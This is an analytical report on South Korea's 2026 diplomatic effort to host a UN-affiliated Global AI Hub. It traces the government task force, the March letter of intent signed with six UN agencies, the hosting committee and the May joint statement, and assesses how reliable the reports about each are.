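Korea's language about an "AI basic society" probably helped its offer more than the hardware did. The official in Cha's office said that treating AI as a basic social good, as opposed to a technology for profit, was "perfectly aligned with the UN's philosophy". That is one party's opinion of its own pitch, but Korea's language does resemble the UN's. In October 2026 the finance minister promised to help build a global AI basic society in which no country is left behind, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026). The UN's development slogan since 2015 has been "Leave no one behind".

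Some Korean proposals also matched the agencies' own work. In February 2026, The Asia Business Daily reported, Cha Ji-ho proposed an "AI Transition Insurance" that would cover lost income while workers changed jobs or retrained. Cha compared AI to the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s and argued that workers were not to blame for either. The ILO could discuss such a proposal on its merits, regardless of its view of Korean chips.

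The same people have been open about what Korea would gain. Cha told The Asia Business Daily in May that designing global standards with UN agencies "will create opportunities for Korean AI companies". An agency might accept this, since most host governments expect some benefit. Standards are a sensitive subject, though, because other member states have companies too and would object if one country's firms helped write the rules.

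Korea's experience as a host also made its offer attractive. The country already houses the Green Climate Fund, and in September 2024 it and the Netherlands co-hosted a summit in Seoul on military uses of AI. Representatives of several dozen states and hundreds of other participants attended. Although a summit is much easier to run than a campus, it introduces officials to one another.

### What agency heads have said, and what others say they said

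Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ITU's secretary-general, gave the clearest first-hand statement of an agency's reasons at the Seoul launch in May. According to ITU, she said that "unchecked AI divides risk becoming AI-driven inequalities" and called initiatives like the hub "essential to ensuring AI serves everyone, everywhere". In that passage she cited the hub's public purpose and did not mention money or chips.

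She was one of four agency heads who gave congratulatory remarks at the event, along with Houngbo, Amy Pope of IOM and Alexander De Croo of UNDP. All four pledged their organizations' full cooperation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea declares Global AI Hub vision with nine international organisations*. They were speaking at a Korean government ceremony, where warm words are normal.

Houngbo has spoken about the proposal more than anyone else. On the day of the launch, he told the labour minister that he appreciated it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Younghoon Proposes Expanded Labor Cooperation in AI Era* (2026). In June, at the ILO's annual conference in Geneva, he told ruling and opposition party lawmakers that he hoped the hub would deepen cooperation, as Herald Business' *Meeting held on sidelines of 114th ILO Conference in Geneva* reported. Most of these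 remarks come from Korean officials or the Korean press, but Houngbo made similar remarks to different people over several weeks, and nothing suggests that the ILO disputed these accounts.

There is less evidence that WHO was open to the offer. In March the prime minister's office said that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, had expressed support along with Houngbo and Pope, according to Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026). WHO also signed the letter of intent, which is better evidence of its interest than the host government's summary of a meeting.

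The most flattering remarks about the plan are the most weakly sourced. People familiar with the talks told The Asia Business Daily that the UN Secretary-General, the Swiss president and senior White House officials had all called it innovative. Cha's team said an unnamed senior UN official had never seen the UN unite and sign an agreement so quickly. The newspaper contrasted this with the years UN negotiations usually take, but the comparison is misleading because those years are spent negotiating binding texts.

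### Seven countries and no visible tender

The same article lists seven countries as competitors for the hub: South Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. A senior Korean official said that others had offered "enormous contributions—far more than Korea did". By this account, Korea was also at a disadvantage because American and European staff preferred to work in Western countries, but it won through competence and vision.

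Neither the UN nor any of the other six governments appears to have confirmed this contest. The UN also appears not to have held a formal tender, with published terms, a deadline and a body to choose the winner, and its loose structure would have made one hard to run.

The timing also makes it doubtful that six other governments had prepared rival offers. On 10 March, according to MLex, the prime minister's office said its new task force would support Korea in discussions about setting up a platform within the UN. The platform was apparently still only an idea, which Korea hoped both to start and to host. Six agencies signed the letter a week later, leaving little time for other governments to prepare offers.

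What is known about the supposed rivals does not fit well either:

- **Switzerland.** President Guy Parmelin asked for a telephone call with the Korean prime minister, which took place on 18 March, the day after the signing. Prime Minister Kim asked for Switzerland's interest in the hub, and Parmelin wanted to keep discussing it, Diplomacy Beyond reported. Digital Watch's *South Korea seeks support for global AI hub* likewise describes Korea as seeking Swiss backing. Switzerland may well have worried about work moving away from Geneva, but this does not sound like a call between a winner and a loser.
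- **The United States.** The prime minister's tour to promote the hub included Washington, and the May article itself reports praise from the White House. A government that was withholding money from the UN would also be an odd candidate to outbid everyone else.
- **China.** In July 2026 it launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. China could have wanted the UN's AI work as well, but it had an alternative under its own control.

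Japan, the UAE and India are all plausible hosts for international AI work, though nothing public ties them to this particular hub.

The story could still be partly true. Several governments may have offered individual agencies money for AI offices or programmes, and Korean negotiators may have heard about those offers in meetings. To officials in Seoul, that could have felt like a bidding war. Separate offers would also explain how agencies short of cash could pass over larger sums, which makes little sense if governments were all bidding for a single hub. The English article carries a note that AI helped translate it, so words such as "bid" may be more definite than what the officials said in Korean.

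The article was premature in reporting that Korea had "succeeded in its bid". Six weeks later, ETNews' *[AI와 디지털전환] 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026), a column on the hub, still described the country as working to attract it.

### Can a US ally be a neutral host?

South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States and hosts American troops. Its chip industry is part of the supply chain that Washington treats as a strategic asset. Breeze in Busan argues that Korea therefore cannot sell itself as neutral ground the way Switzerland can, and that trying to do so would invite suspicion.

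The prime minister's March trip shows how closely Korea's relationships with the United States and the UN overlap. Before he left, officials expected him to discuss tariffs and a bill supporting Korea's promised $350 billion investment in the United States with Vice President JD Vance, according to New Kerala's *S. Korea PM Kim Visits US for UN AI Hub Bid*. He would then go to New York to talk to the UN about the hub. A government with that much at stake in Washington might struggle to resist American pressure over, for example, which countries' engineers could use the hub's computers.

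Washington and the UN have since moved further apart on AI. At the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump said the United States completely rejected any attempt to control the technology. Secretary-General Guterres compared its dangers to those of nuclear weapons and called for a multilateral system with independent oversight to manage them. French president Emmanuel Macron proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open model, so that nobody became a "vassal" of the great powers (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). The hub would be safer from this dispute if it kept to practical work such as disease forecasting and job training, because moving into safety rules or standards would put South Korea under pressure from both sides.

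Breeze in Busan answers the objection by arguing for different criteria: a host should be predictable, have clear laws and a competent administration, and not use the international body for its own short-term ends. It argues that a middle power has some advantages by these criteria, because the United States would dominate anything it hosted and China's system of state control would make many governments wary. It also proposes safeguards, including wide access to the hub's programmes, published legal terms, a clear multilateral mandate, and distance from the promotion of Korean industry.

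The locations of UN headquarters support this reply. UNDP and UNICEF are based in New York, and WFP is based in Rome, the capital of a NATO member. If an alliance with Washington disqualified a host, much of the UN system would have to move. The stronger worry is whether South Korea meets the substitute test.

Korea's political unpredictability is one difficulty. President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, a week after Lee's party launched the committee that officials describe as the hub's origin. Parliament overturned the decree within hours and the courts later removed Yoon from office. The institutions worked, but an agency choosing a home for decades will still take the crisis into account. Korean presidents also serve a single five-year term. Lee's ends in 2030, about three years after the planned opening, and his successor may care less about AI basic society. Opposition lawmakers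 attended the June meeting with Houngbo, a small but useful sign that interest in working with the ILO on AI extends beyond one party.

Seoul may find it harder to show restraint in how it promotes the hub. In July 2026 Lee met the heads of Korean and foreign technology companies in San Francisco and pledged to make Korea a core nation in an "irreplaceable" global AI supply chain (Nguyen, 2026, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*). The ETNews column that month carried a headline describing the hub as the "Geneva of the AI era", designed by South Korea. Breeze in Busan had advised Seoul to avoid such language, since it presents a shared facility as a national prize and invites comparison with Geneva, which Korea cannot replace.

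The agencies can protect themselves against a disappointing host by keeping other partners. According to UNDP (2026), De Croo spent three days in Shanghai that July as part of Guterres's delegation to China's main AI conference, and met officials and companies to strengthen cooperation on AI. UNDP also had its centre in Rome and its declaration with Germany, and signing a letter with Seoul did not require it to turn down anyone else.

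## The task force and the talks in New York, 10 to 16 March 2026

Prime Minister Kim Min-seok began the formal campaign for the hub on Tuesday 10 March 2026 by convening a cross-government task force. Two days later he left for the United States, and on 17 March he was in Geneva for the signing of the letter of intent.

The public had little warning of the trip. On 9 March, Kim's office announced that he would attend the Boao Forum, a conference in southern China, later that month. The Korea Times' *PM to attend Boao Forum in China this month* (2026) counted this as his second trip abroad since taking office, after a visit to Washington in January, and did not include a trip to New York and Geneva in between. The agencies probably knew much earlier, because six organizations with separate legal offices could hardly have cleared even a non-binding joint text in a week. Korean officials had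 therefore probably done much of the negotiating before the task force first met.

### Who was on the task force

Kim chaired the task force, with presidential secretary Kim Woo-chang and lawmaker Cha Ji-ho as coordinators. MLex described it as "pan-government", and Asia Business Daily later said that the administration, the ruling party and the presidential office had jointly formed it. Any formal division of tasks among ministries is less clear than the individual roles, but the foreign ministry and Cha handled contacts with the agencies, and a vice minister from the science ministry signed for Korea in Geneva.

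Asia Business Daily reported that when the prime minister, Cha or the foreign ministry met with international organizations late at night, Kim Woo-chang would revise the strategy with the president's office at dawn. The account comes from officials praising their own team, but the hours are plausible given the time difference between Seoul and the agencies' headquarters.

It was unusual for a lawmaker who was not a minister to help run a government task force, as Cha did. He brought contacts that the ministries lacked, and his presence kept the party that controlled parliament close to the project. His role also tied the hub more closely to one party, which could become a problem if the agencies are still negotiating when another party takes power.

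Breeze in Busan argues that the task force and the Geneva letter together changed the proposal's status within the Korean government. Many ideas appear in government speeches for years without going further, but once the prime minister's office had taken charge of this one and several agencies had put their names to it, ministries had to start thinking about budgets, laws and possible host cities. That seems right, although officials could not yet have planned any of this in detail on 10 March, because they had not decided what the hub would be.

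### Three descriptions in nine days

The government's description of the hub changed noticeably between the task force's first meeting and Kim's call with the Swiss president on 18 March.

| Date | How officials or news reports described the hub | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The headquarters of a new platform to coordinate AI matters across UN agencies | Probably a mandate from member states, since governments oversee coordination in the UN system |
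| 12 March | An initiative bringing together UN bodies and Korea's public and private sectors to produce AI solutions to global problems | The consent of each agency that takes part, and money |
| 18 March | An international programme to advance discussion of technology, rules and education in AI | A role distinct from the UN's existing forums on AI |

The wording of 10 March comes from MLex's English summary of a Korean statement, so "headquarters" and "coordinate" may be stronger than the original. The description of 12 March comes from *South Korea* (2026), a news agency report on the trip that the Indian outlet Lokmat Times carried. The last description is what Kim told President Parmelin, according to his office. It comes from *PM discusses AI hub cooperation with Swiss president* (2026), a Yonhap report that KPL, the Lao state news agency, republished.

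Some of the variation may reflect the audience. Switzerland hosts ITU and many of the UN's discussions on AI, so a programme of discussion and education would have sounded less threatening there than a new headquarters. But the differences matter to an agency deciding whether to take part. A body that coordinates other agencies' work gains some influence over them, which they tend to guard against. A shared workshop requires much less of them, because each can join the projects it likes and ignore the rest.

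The workshop was also the version Korea was most likely to get. Breeze in Busan suggested that the bid might eventually produce something narrower than the government's rhetoric implied, such as a training platform, a regional centre for carrying out projects, or a set of functions spread over several sites.

The name was also provisional. Lokmat Times called the project the "tentatively named" UN AI hub on 12 March, but the letter signed five days later concerned a "Global AI Hub". Officials do not appear to have explained the change. One possible reason is that the UN controls the use of its name. In 1946 the General Assembly asked member states to prevent anyone from using it without the Secretary-General's authorization. The new name also suited a project that would later include development banks from outside the UN system.

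### Two days in Washington

News reports before the trip said Kim was going to the United States to promote the bid and meet senior officials, but his known meetings in Washington were about other things.

Kim met Vice President JD Vance at the White House on the afternoon of 12 March. The National Assembly had just passed a law to carry out Korea's promised $350 billion investment in the United States, and Kim presented it as proof that Seoul would keep its word. *Prime Minister Kim Meets U.S. Vice President Vance* (Financial News, 2026) reports that they also discussed nuclear-powered submarines, shipbuilding, critical minerals and North Korea, but does not mention the hub.

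US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined the talks with Vance. Greer's office had recently begun proceedings that could lead to tariffs on 16 economies, including South Korea, China and Japan. Kim said Greer had told him that Korea was not specifically targeted and could end up in a better position than others, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Min-seok* (2026). With tariffs and such a large investment at stake, Kim would have had good reason to go to Washington that week even if he had not been promoting the hub.

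On 13 March Kim met Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey. The senator's office said in a statement that day that the two had discussed biotech, immigration and the security alliance (*Senator Kim Emphasizes Commitment to U.S.-ROK Strategic Alliance, Economic Ties*, 2026).

The prime minister also had an unscheduled meeting of about 20 minutes with President Trump in the Oval Office. Paula White-Cain, who runs the White House faith office, introduced them after meeting Kim in a room nearby. Kim told Korean reporters that Trump had spent much of the time asking for his views on North Korea, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim* (2026). Trump agreed that Kim could send him a memorandum in English about North Korea before leaving the country.

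The hub may still have come up, since most of the accounts come from the Korean side and meeting summaries leave things out. Asia Business Daily's sources later claimed that senior White House officials had called the plan innovative, so a member of the delegation may have raised it in a less prominent conversation. But the government would have had good reason to publicize support from Vance or Trump at the time, as it publicized support from agency heads in Geneva a few days later. Kim may also have preferred not to press a UN project on an administration that was withholding money from the UN.

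The most useful support the United States could have offered was a promise not to object to the hub. The United States sits on the governing bodies of most of the agencies involved, where its delegates can question new offices and spending. There is no public evidence that Kim obtained or asked for such a promise.

The hub was the main reason given for Kim's week-long trip and the planned subject of the talks in New York and Geneva. Kim spent the first two days in Washington and seems to have devoted little or no time there to the hub.

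### The New York meetings

Kim planned to visit three organizations in New York and discuss the hub with their heads. Neither side appears to have disclosed who attended the talks, what Kim requested or how each organization replied. The organizations' later actions give some idea of how they received the proposal.

| Organization | Head | Signed the letter on 17 March? | Later evidence of interest |
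|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | António Guterres | No | Unnamed sources in Korea say he called the plan innovative |
| UNICEF | Catherine Russell | No | Russell discussed the hub with Kim in Seoul in April |
| UNDP | Alexander De Croo | Yes | De Croo pledged full cooperation at the May launch |

Any meetings in New York probably took place between Saturday 14 March and Monday 16 March. Kim was still in Washington on Friday, and he attended the signing in Geneva on Tuesday 17 March. According to Diplomacy Beyond, he met the heads of the ILO, IOM and WHO separately before the ceremony. If he held all those talks on Tuesday, he could have worked in New York on Monday and flown overnight, but if he held any of them on Monday, he must have done his New York business over the weekend. His exact departure and arrival times do not appear to be public.

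The Korean government released less detail about New York than about Geneva, where the prime minister's office named the three agency heads and said they supported the initiative. A similar statement from Guterres would have been more valuable to Seoul than any of theirs, so its absence suggests that he offered encouragement at most. More than two months later, the press cited anonymous sources as saying he had called the plan "innovative". Even if he did, that does not mean he agreed that South Korea should host the hub.

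UNDP gave a much firmer response, signing the letter within days of Kim's planned visit. It already had a policy centre in Seoul, and its officials had probably seen the text before Kim reached New York.

UNICEF took longer. Park (2026) reported in *UNICEF executive director visits Seoul to discuss AI hub partnership* that Russell travelled to Seoul at the end of April for talks that included a partnership on the hub. On 28 April UNICEF and the National Assembly signed a joint commitment on development cooperation for children. UNICEF (2026) confirmed that the hub was a central focus of Russell's talks with Kim. This is the best evidence from any of the three organizations of what they discussed with the prime minister. UNICEF described the hub as an initiative of the Korean government, whereas in March the prime minister's office had called it a platform within the UN.

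As with the ILO, the talks covered funding and existing projects as well as the hub. Kim and Russell discussed climate programmes reaching more than a million children, and several lawmakers told Russell they would push for a larger aid budget. UNICEF pointed out that Korea benefits too, since EuBiologics, a Korean supplier, had won more than 100 billion won in UNICEF contracts. Korea and UNICEF had reasons to stay on good terms whether or not the hub went ahead.

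### What Guterres could and could not give

Guterres could help by letting Korea use the UN's name, encouraging agency heads at meetings of the Chief Executives Board, or proposing that some of the Secretariat's own AI work move to Korea. ESCAP, the Secretariat's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, already has its East and North-East Asia office in Songdo, Korea.

Guterres's influence varied by agency. The Secretary-General appoints the head of UNICEF after consulting its board, and the head of UNDP subject to confirmation by the General Assembly. He has no such role at WHO, where member states elect the head, or at the ILO, where a governing body of governments, employers and workers elects the head. A recommendation from him might therefore have had more influence at UNDP than at the agencies Kim was about to visit in Geneva, but even at UNDP the governments on the executive board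 oversee the budget.

These limits mattered for the Korean delegation's two-stage plan, which was to begin with a joint platform. An agency can apply AI to its own projects on its own authority, but a joint platform needs several organizations to contribute people and money to something none of them controls.

Guterres had reason to like the idea because it resembled the joint knowledge hubs in his UN80 reforms. But those hubs were not meant to create a new institution, so he could more easily have welcomed a plan to pool existing staff than the new headquarters MLex described on 10 March. His term also ends on 31 December 2026, before the hub is due to open, and his successor could take a different view.

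Officials had probably settled most of the list of signatories through separate talks, and Prime Minister Kim's visit gave the agencies an occasion to sign. The itinerary that Lokmat Times published before he left included five organizations in New York and Geneva besides the UN Secretariat. Four of them signed the letter, but UNICEF did not. The other two signatories, ITU and WFP, were not on the itinerary.

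## The letter of intent in Geneva and the hosting committee, 17 to 24 March 2026

Ryu Je-myung, South Korea's second vice minister of science and ICT, signed the letter of intent in Geneva on 17 March 2026. Representatives of the ILO, IOM, ITU, WHO, WFP and UNDP also signed. Diplomacy Beyond reported that Prime Minister Kim Min-seok attended the ceremony and that Cha Ji-ho, Kim Woo-chang and officials from several ministries had travelled with him.

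Some reports date the signing to 18 March. Seoul is eight hours ahead of Geneva in March, and the prime minister's office announced the signing that Wednesday, according to *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with 6 UN Agencies* (Gokce, 2026), a report for Turkey's Anadolu news agency.

The prime minister attended but left the signing to Ryu. A vice minister normally needs written authority from the state to sign a treaty, but no one needs it to sign a letter of intent. The choice of Ryu therefore suited a document that obliges no one to create or fund anything. Neither side appears to have named the people who signed for the agencies. Their rank matters because a director-general's signature is better evidence of an agency's priorities than a partnerships official's.

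### What the letter settled

Neither the government nor the agencies appear to have published the letter, so outsiders have to rely on summaries. According to the fullest one, in Diplomacy Beyond, the letter's main point is that the signatories are willing to cooperate on establishing a Global AI Hub in South Korea. Each agency said it was willing to engage further, and the government and the six agencies were to negotiate governance, structure and funding later.

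Breeze in Busan listed what was still missing on 28 March, eleven days after the signing. Together, the two accounts give this picture:

| Matter | Position after the signing |
|---|---|
| Site | In South Korea, with no city chosen |
| Money | No operating budget and no agreed division of costs |
| Staff | No staffing model and no defined transfer of UN work to Korea |
| Legal form | No headquarters agreement; governance and structure left to later talks |
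| Dates | No public roadmap |

The letter's only real value to Seoul is that six agencies signed a text placing the hub in South Korea, which no government speech could have achieved. There is no sign, however, that the agencies promised to work only with Korea or to refuse similar offers from other governments.

Leaving out details such as staff, costs and a host city probably made the letter possible. An agency's lawyers can approve a statement of willingness fairly quickly, but a clause on staff or costs would usually also need approval from the budget office and perhaps the governing body. Naming a city would have started a dispute among Korean local governments before the agencies had agreed to anything. But the omissions left every difficult question unresolved when the delegation flew home.

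### Six agencies with different work

Breeze in Busan attached much importance to the list of signatories. It argued that if ITU alone had signed, the project might have looked like another country borrowing the prestige of AI. Instead, the six agencies cover practical fields in which governments already have to deal with the technology. The last column below gives the work that Breeze in Busan thought each agency could do in Korea.

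| Agency | Headquarters | Possible work in Korea |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | Geneva | Retraining for workers under pressure from automation; tools to measure changes in the workforce |
| WHO | Geneva | AI in health systems; safety and confidence in regulation |
| ITU | Geneva | Talks on standards; helping different digital systems work together |
| IOM | Geneva | Migration, identity and data that crosses borders |
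| WFP | Rome | Logistics, disaster response and field operations |
| UNDP | New York | Development policy and the use of AI by governments |

These are a journalist's suggestions, and the agencies had not adopted them. Breeze in Busan called the lack of a defined programme perhaps the most urgent weakness in the Korean discussion, because Seoul had yet to explain what the hub would do that was not already being done elsewhere. The breadth of the list is also a drawback, because six agencies with little work in common may need different kinds of specialists, data and partners, and could end up sharing little more than a building.

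UNESCO was absent, although it leads the UN's inter-agency working group on AI with ITU and was helping ITU coordinate the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A hub that dealt with education or rules for AI would overlap with UNESCO's work.

Before the ceremony, the prime minister met separately with Gilbert Houngbo of the ILO, Amy Pope of IOM and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of WHO to explain Seoul's hosting plan. His office said that all three supported it and agreed to communicate closely on the details, Diplomacy Beyond reported. The talks came too late to change the letter much, so they probably served mainly to win the personal backing of leaders who could push the project through their own organizations, though agreeing to communicate is a small commitment.

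Reports of the visit mention no similar meeting with Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of ITU. This is a little surprising, because ITU is also in Geneva and runs the UN's largest AI programme. ITU still signed the letter, and Bogdan-Martin came to Seoul for the launch in May.

### Why UNICEF did not sign

UNICEF was on the prime minister's itinerary in New York but did not sign the letter of intent in Geneva. Neither UNICEF nor the Korean government appears to have said why.

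Comments six weeks later by UNICEF's executive director, Catherine Russell, suggest a delay more than a refusal. Before visiting Seoul in April, Russell told Park in a written interview that UNICEF and Korea were moving toward their own letter of intent, which she called "a significant step". She wanted the hub to become "a credible multilateral platform" with strong governance, sustainable financing and robust safeguards, especially for children. She named privacy violations, biased systems and misuse as the risks, and said protection had to be part of the technology from the start.

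The March letter left governance and financing open, so UNICEF may have wanted to know more before signing, or it may have needed longer to clear the text. A dispute over money seems unlikely, because Korea contributes $228.5 million a year to UNICEF from public and private sources and ranked sixth among its donors in 2025.

Russell also said that UNICEF wanted "a formal staff presence within the Hub" and was therefore working toward a host country agreement as well. That went further than what is known of the letter the six agencies had signed. It also suggests that the hub could rest on several agreements, one for each agency that sends staff, so that a slow negotiation with one agency would not have to delay the others. Digital Today reported that by 21 May UNICEF had publicly joined the project, along with UNHCR and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

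### Twenty minutes with the Swiss president

On Wednesday 18 March, while still in Switzerland, Prime Minister Kim spoke by telephone for 20 minutes with the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, who had asked for the call. Kim said South Korea hoped to contribute as a country with strong information technology, and asked Switzerland to take an interest in the hub. Parmelin said he hoped to strengthen ties between the two countries and to continue discussing the hub, according to the account from Kim's office that KPL carried.

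In the account from Kim's office, Parmelin neither backed the hub nor objected to it. People close to the talks told the Korean press in May that he had found the plan innovative, which Kim's office had not mentioned.

The Swiss government does not seem to have explained its interest publicly, but the reasons are fairly clear. Four of the six signatories are headquartered in Geneva, and any AI team they sent to Korea might otherwise have worked in Geneva. The city was also due to host the UN's two main AI gatherings of the year in a single week. On 25 March, eight days after signing the letter, ITU issued a press release titled *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026). In a circular about the gatherings, ITU described Geneva as "the central forum" for shaping a shared approach to AI.

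Part of what Korea was proposing already existed in Geneva, where Ryu signed the letter. In July 2025 the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC) launched an AI hub there for the whole UN system. According to UNICC's *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment* (2025), the hub offers training for UN staff and a secure environment where UN bodies can try out AI systems and reuse one another's data and models.

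Kim's description of the hub as a programme of discussion and education may not have reassured Parmelin much, because Geneva already hosts discussions about rules. Parmelin might have had less to worry about if Kim had stressed applied projects, which could take place in Korea while governments kept meeting in Switzerland.

An agency can support both Korea and Geneva, as ITU did when it signed the letter about Korea and promoted Geneva a week later. This was possible because the letter did not call for ITU to move anything. The two would conflict only if an agency had to decide where to put a particular team, and by the end of March none had publicly made such a decision.

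### The hosting committee of 24 March

In Geneva, the prime minister said he would chair a new committee on the hub and linked the project to Korea's ambition to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The committee met at the government complex in central Seoul on 24 March, a week after the signing.

Little public information is available about the meeting. A Yonhap photograph that Asia Business Daily published in May shows Kim Woo-chang reporting to the "Global AI Hub Attraction Committee". According to the caption, he covered the project's progress and future plans. The progress must have included the letter, but there appears to be no public record of what he said about the plans, or of the committee's full membership and legal powers.

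The new committee differed from the task force most clearly in rank. Breeze in Busan described it as a "higher-level national committee" and argued that such a project could not stay inside one ministry, because it involves law, foreign policy, finance, local government and urban planning. The timing suggests that the purpose changed too. The task force's original job was to support Korea in talks with the UN, but after Geneva the government also had to prepare an offer at home, with a site, a budget and legal terms.

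Much of the leadership stayed the same. The prime minister led both bodies, and Kim Woo-chang, one of the task force's two coordinators, gave the report on 24 March. The committee did not replace the task force, which Asia Business Daily reported in late May was making final preparations for a launch in 2027. Most likely, the task force did the daily work and the committee gave it political backing, though the government does not seem to have explained this publicly.

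Whatever its formal powers, a committee of this rank is most useful for settling disputes within the government, such as which ministry pays for the building or who negotiates immunities. It could not make decisions for parliament or the agencies.

Because the committee was tied to the prime minister's office, a change of prime minister could also affect it. Han Seong-sook became prime minister on 1 July, about three months after the committee met. Han's first official engagement was a meeting with ministers responsible for AI, and Han called for policy to move quickly, according to the news agency Newspim. AI remained a priority, but Han's predecessor, Kim Min-seok, had met Houngbo, Pope and Tedros in Geneva, and those relationships would not automatically pass to Han.

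### From "UN AI Hub" to "Global AI Hub"

The name changed between 12 March and the signing, but Diplomacy Beyond's report on the signing used the new name only for the letter and still used the old one for what South Korea hoped to launch.

The UN's control over its name may not have been the only reason for the change. The six agencies could not speak for the UN as a whole, and the UN Secretariat had not signed. The old name was also easy to confuse with the computing centre's AI hub in Geneva and with the UN AI Resource Hub, the online portal. Any of these would have been enough for an agency's lawyers to ask for a change, although Korean officials may have made it on their own initiative.

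The UN label remained in use in Korea. In July the headline of the ETNews column combined the two names as "UN Global AI Hub". Incheon used the same name on 23 July, when the city met representatives of 15 international organizations based in Songdo to discuss its bid. Mayor Park Chan-dae described the project as a UN-affiliated platform, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives*.

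The label "UN AI hub" suggests that the UN has created the hub or taken responsibility for it, but the letter of intent did neither. "Global AI Hub" is vaguer, so it is more accurate. A city might still keep the UN label because voters and investors know what the UN is.

### A victory or permission to prepare

Many Koreans could reasonably have concluded that spring that their country had won the bid. In April, President Lee gave Cha Ji-ho a plaque of appreciation for his work on AI basic society policies. In May, an Asia Business Daily article declared the bid a success and reported growing confidence in the president's office that securing the hub meant Korea was ready to go beyond the "AI Big Three". By then, the May joint statement had added to the excitement, though it was no more binding than the letter.

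Breeze in Busan had warned against this reading two months earlier. It argued that Korea had secured only "the right to prepare seriously" and now had to show that its preparation deserved the agencies' interest. It was equally critical of people who dismissed the letter as theatre. The case for a Korean hub had come largely from Koreans before March, but a failure to prepare would now be visible abroad.

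Later events mostly support the view that the Geneva letter helped draw in other agencies but did not secure the hub for South Korea. Three more agencies joined the project within about two months. In late May the government was still choosing a city and negotiating with the UN over how many staff would come and what share of them would be Korean. At least some of this would have been settled if South Korea had already won the hub.

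Breeze in Busan also wrote that the letter gave Korea "leverage". It did so within the Korean government, where officials could now point to six outside partners when they asked for money or legal changes. Whether it gave Korea leverage over the agencies is more doubtful. They could lose interest with little consequence, while Korean politicians had begun to tell the public that the hub was Korea's. That would make it harder for the government to refuse if an agency asked it to pay for more posts or accept broader immunities.

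## The May 2026 joint statement and what the hub is meant to do

On 21 May 2026, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok hosted a "vision declaration" ceremony for the hub at the Grand Hyatt in Seoul. The government issued a joint statement that day with nine UN agencies. UNICEF, the refugee agency UNHCR and the environment programme UNEP had joined the six agencies that signed the letter of intent in March.

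The official text of the statement does not appear to be widely available, so this account relies on press reports. The fullest, by DigitalToday, lists three functions for the hub. In March, officials had described the project in several ways.

### Who came to Seoul

A photograph of the ceremony, which 박 reproduced in June with a caption, shows the agencies' representatives beside the prime minister. Four agencies sent their heads: Gilbert Houngbo of the ILO, Amy Pope of the IOM, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the ITU and Alexander De Croo of UNDP. (DigitalToday's English report instead names Achim Steiner, De Croo's predecessor.) UNHCR sent its deputy high commissioner, Kelly Clements. UNICEF and WFP also sent senior deputies, and UNEP sent a director. The group was high-ranking for a project with no site or operating budget, and its attendance is better evidence of the agencies' interest than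 the March letter.

DigitalToday lists WHO among the participants, but the caption names nobody from WHO, so it is unclear who represented the organization. The absence of a senior figure may be due to a clash with the annual assembly of WHO's member states, which usually takes place in Geneva in the second half of May.

WHO's interest became clearer in October, when its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, came to Seoul and announced a declaration on AI in health care with the Korean health minister, Jeong Eun-kyeong. They plan to use the hub to connect the development of medical AI with testing, training for specialists and wider use in low- and middle-income countries, according to 이 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 韓·WHO '서울선언'…의료AI 검증·인력양성·국제 확산 추진*. No other agency appears to have set out such a specific programme for the hub.

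It is harder to tell what the five development banks agreed to. They were the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration. DigitalToday wrote that they "also joined", and The Asia Business Daily reported that Korea announced the statement jointly with the agencies and the banks. But a July column in ETNews said only that the banks had expressed willingness to take part.

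None of these accounts mentions a bank signing anything, and the caption names no bank representative. The banks probably allowed the government to present them as parties to a declaration of shared aims. That would have committed them to little, because a bank's board still has to approve each loan or grant. The finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, hopes to link the hub to a separate centre for the banks, so that the banks could finance wider use of tools the agencies had tested.

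The government, agencies and banks agreed to draw up a phased plan through working groups and to maintain a permanent channel of communication. In July the science, finance and foreign ministries briefed diplomats from more than 60 countries on the hub (이, 2026, *정부, 주한 외교단에 '글로벌 AI 허브' 합동 브리핑…60여개국 참석*). Diplomats were a sensible audience because governments approve the agencies' budgets. The working groups do not appear to have published a plan by early December.

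### Policy and technical standards

The hub's first function is to promote the use of AI in developing countries through policy, and to set technical standards and guidelines. A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as how a clinic's computer records a blood test so that a hospital's computer can read it, or how accurate a diagnostic tool must be before doctors use it. A health ministry with few technical staff would struggle to write such a standard alone, and without one it has to rely on the seller's claims about a product.

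On the day of the ceremony, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, met Bogdan-Martin and pointed to the country's nine terms on ITU's council and its part in setting standards for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks (DigitalToday). The hub could draft a standard or test whether one works, but ITU's members would have to approve any draft through their own procedures before it became an ITU standard.

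During his visit, Houngbo was due to go to the Seoul Employment Center, where job seekers can use AI interviews, and he called Korea's use of AI in employment services "an excellent policy case that can be applied to developing countries", The Asia Business Daily reported. President Lee met him the next day and wanted the ILO's help in responding to AI taking over human jobs, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee, ILO chief discuss S. Korea's global AI hub initiative*.

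Korea's employment services might be difficult to copy. Software that matches people to jobs needs records of workers and vacancies. Korea has plenty of these, but the ILO estimates that more than half of the world's workers have informal jobs, and the share is much higher in poorer countries. Labour ministries in those countries may learn more from how Korea tested its system than from the software.

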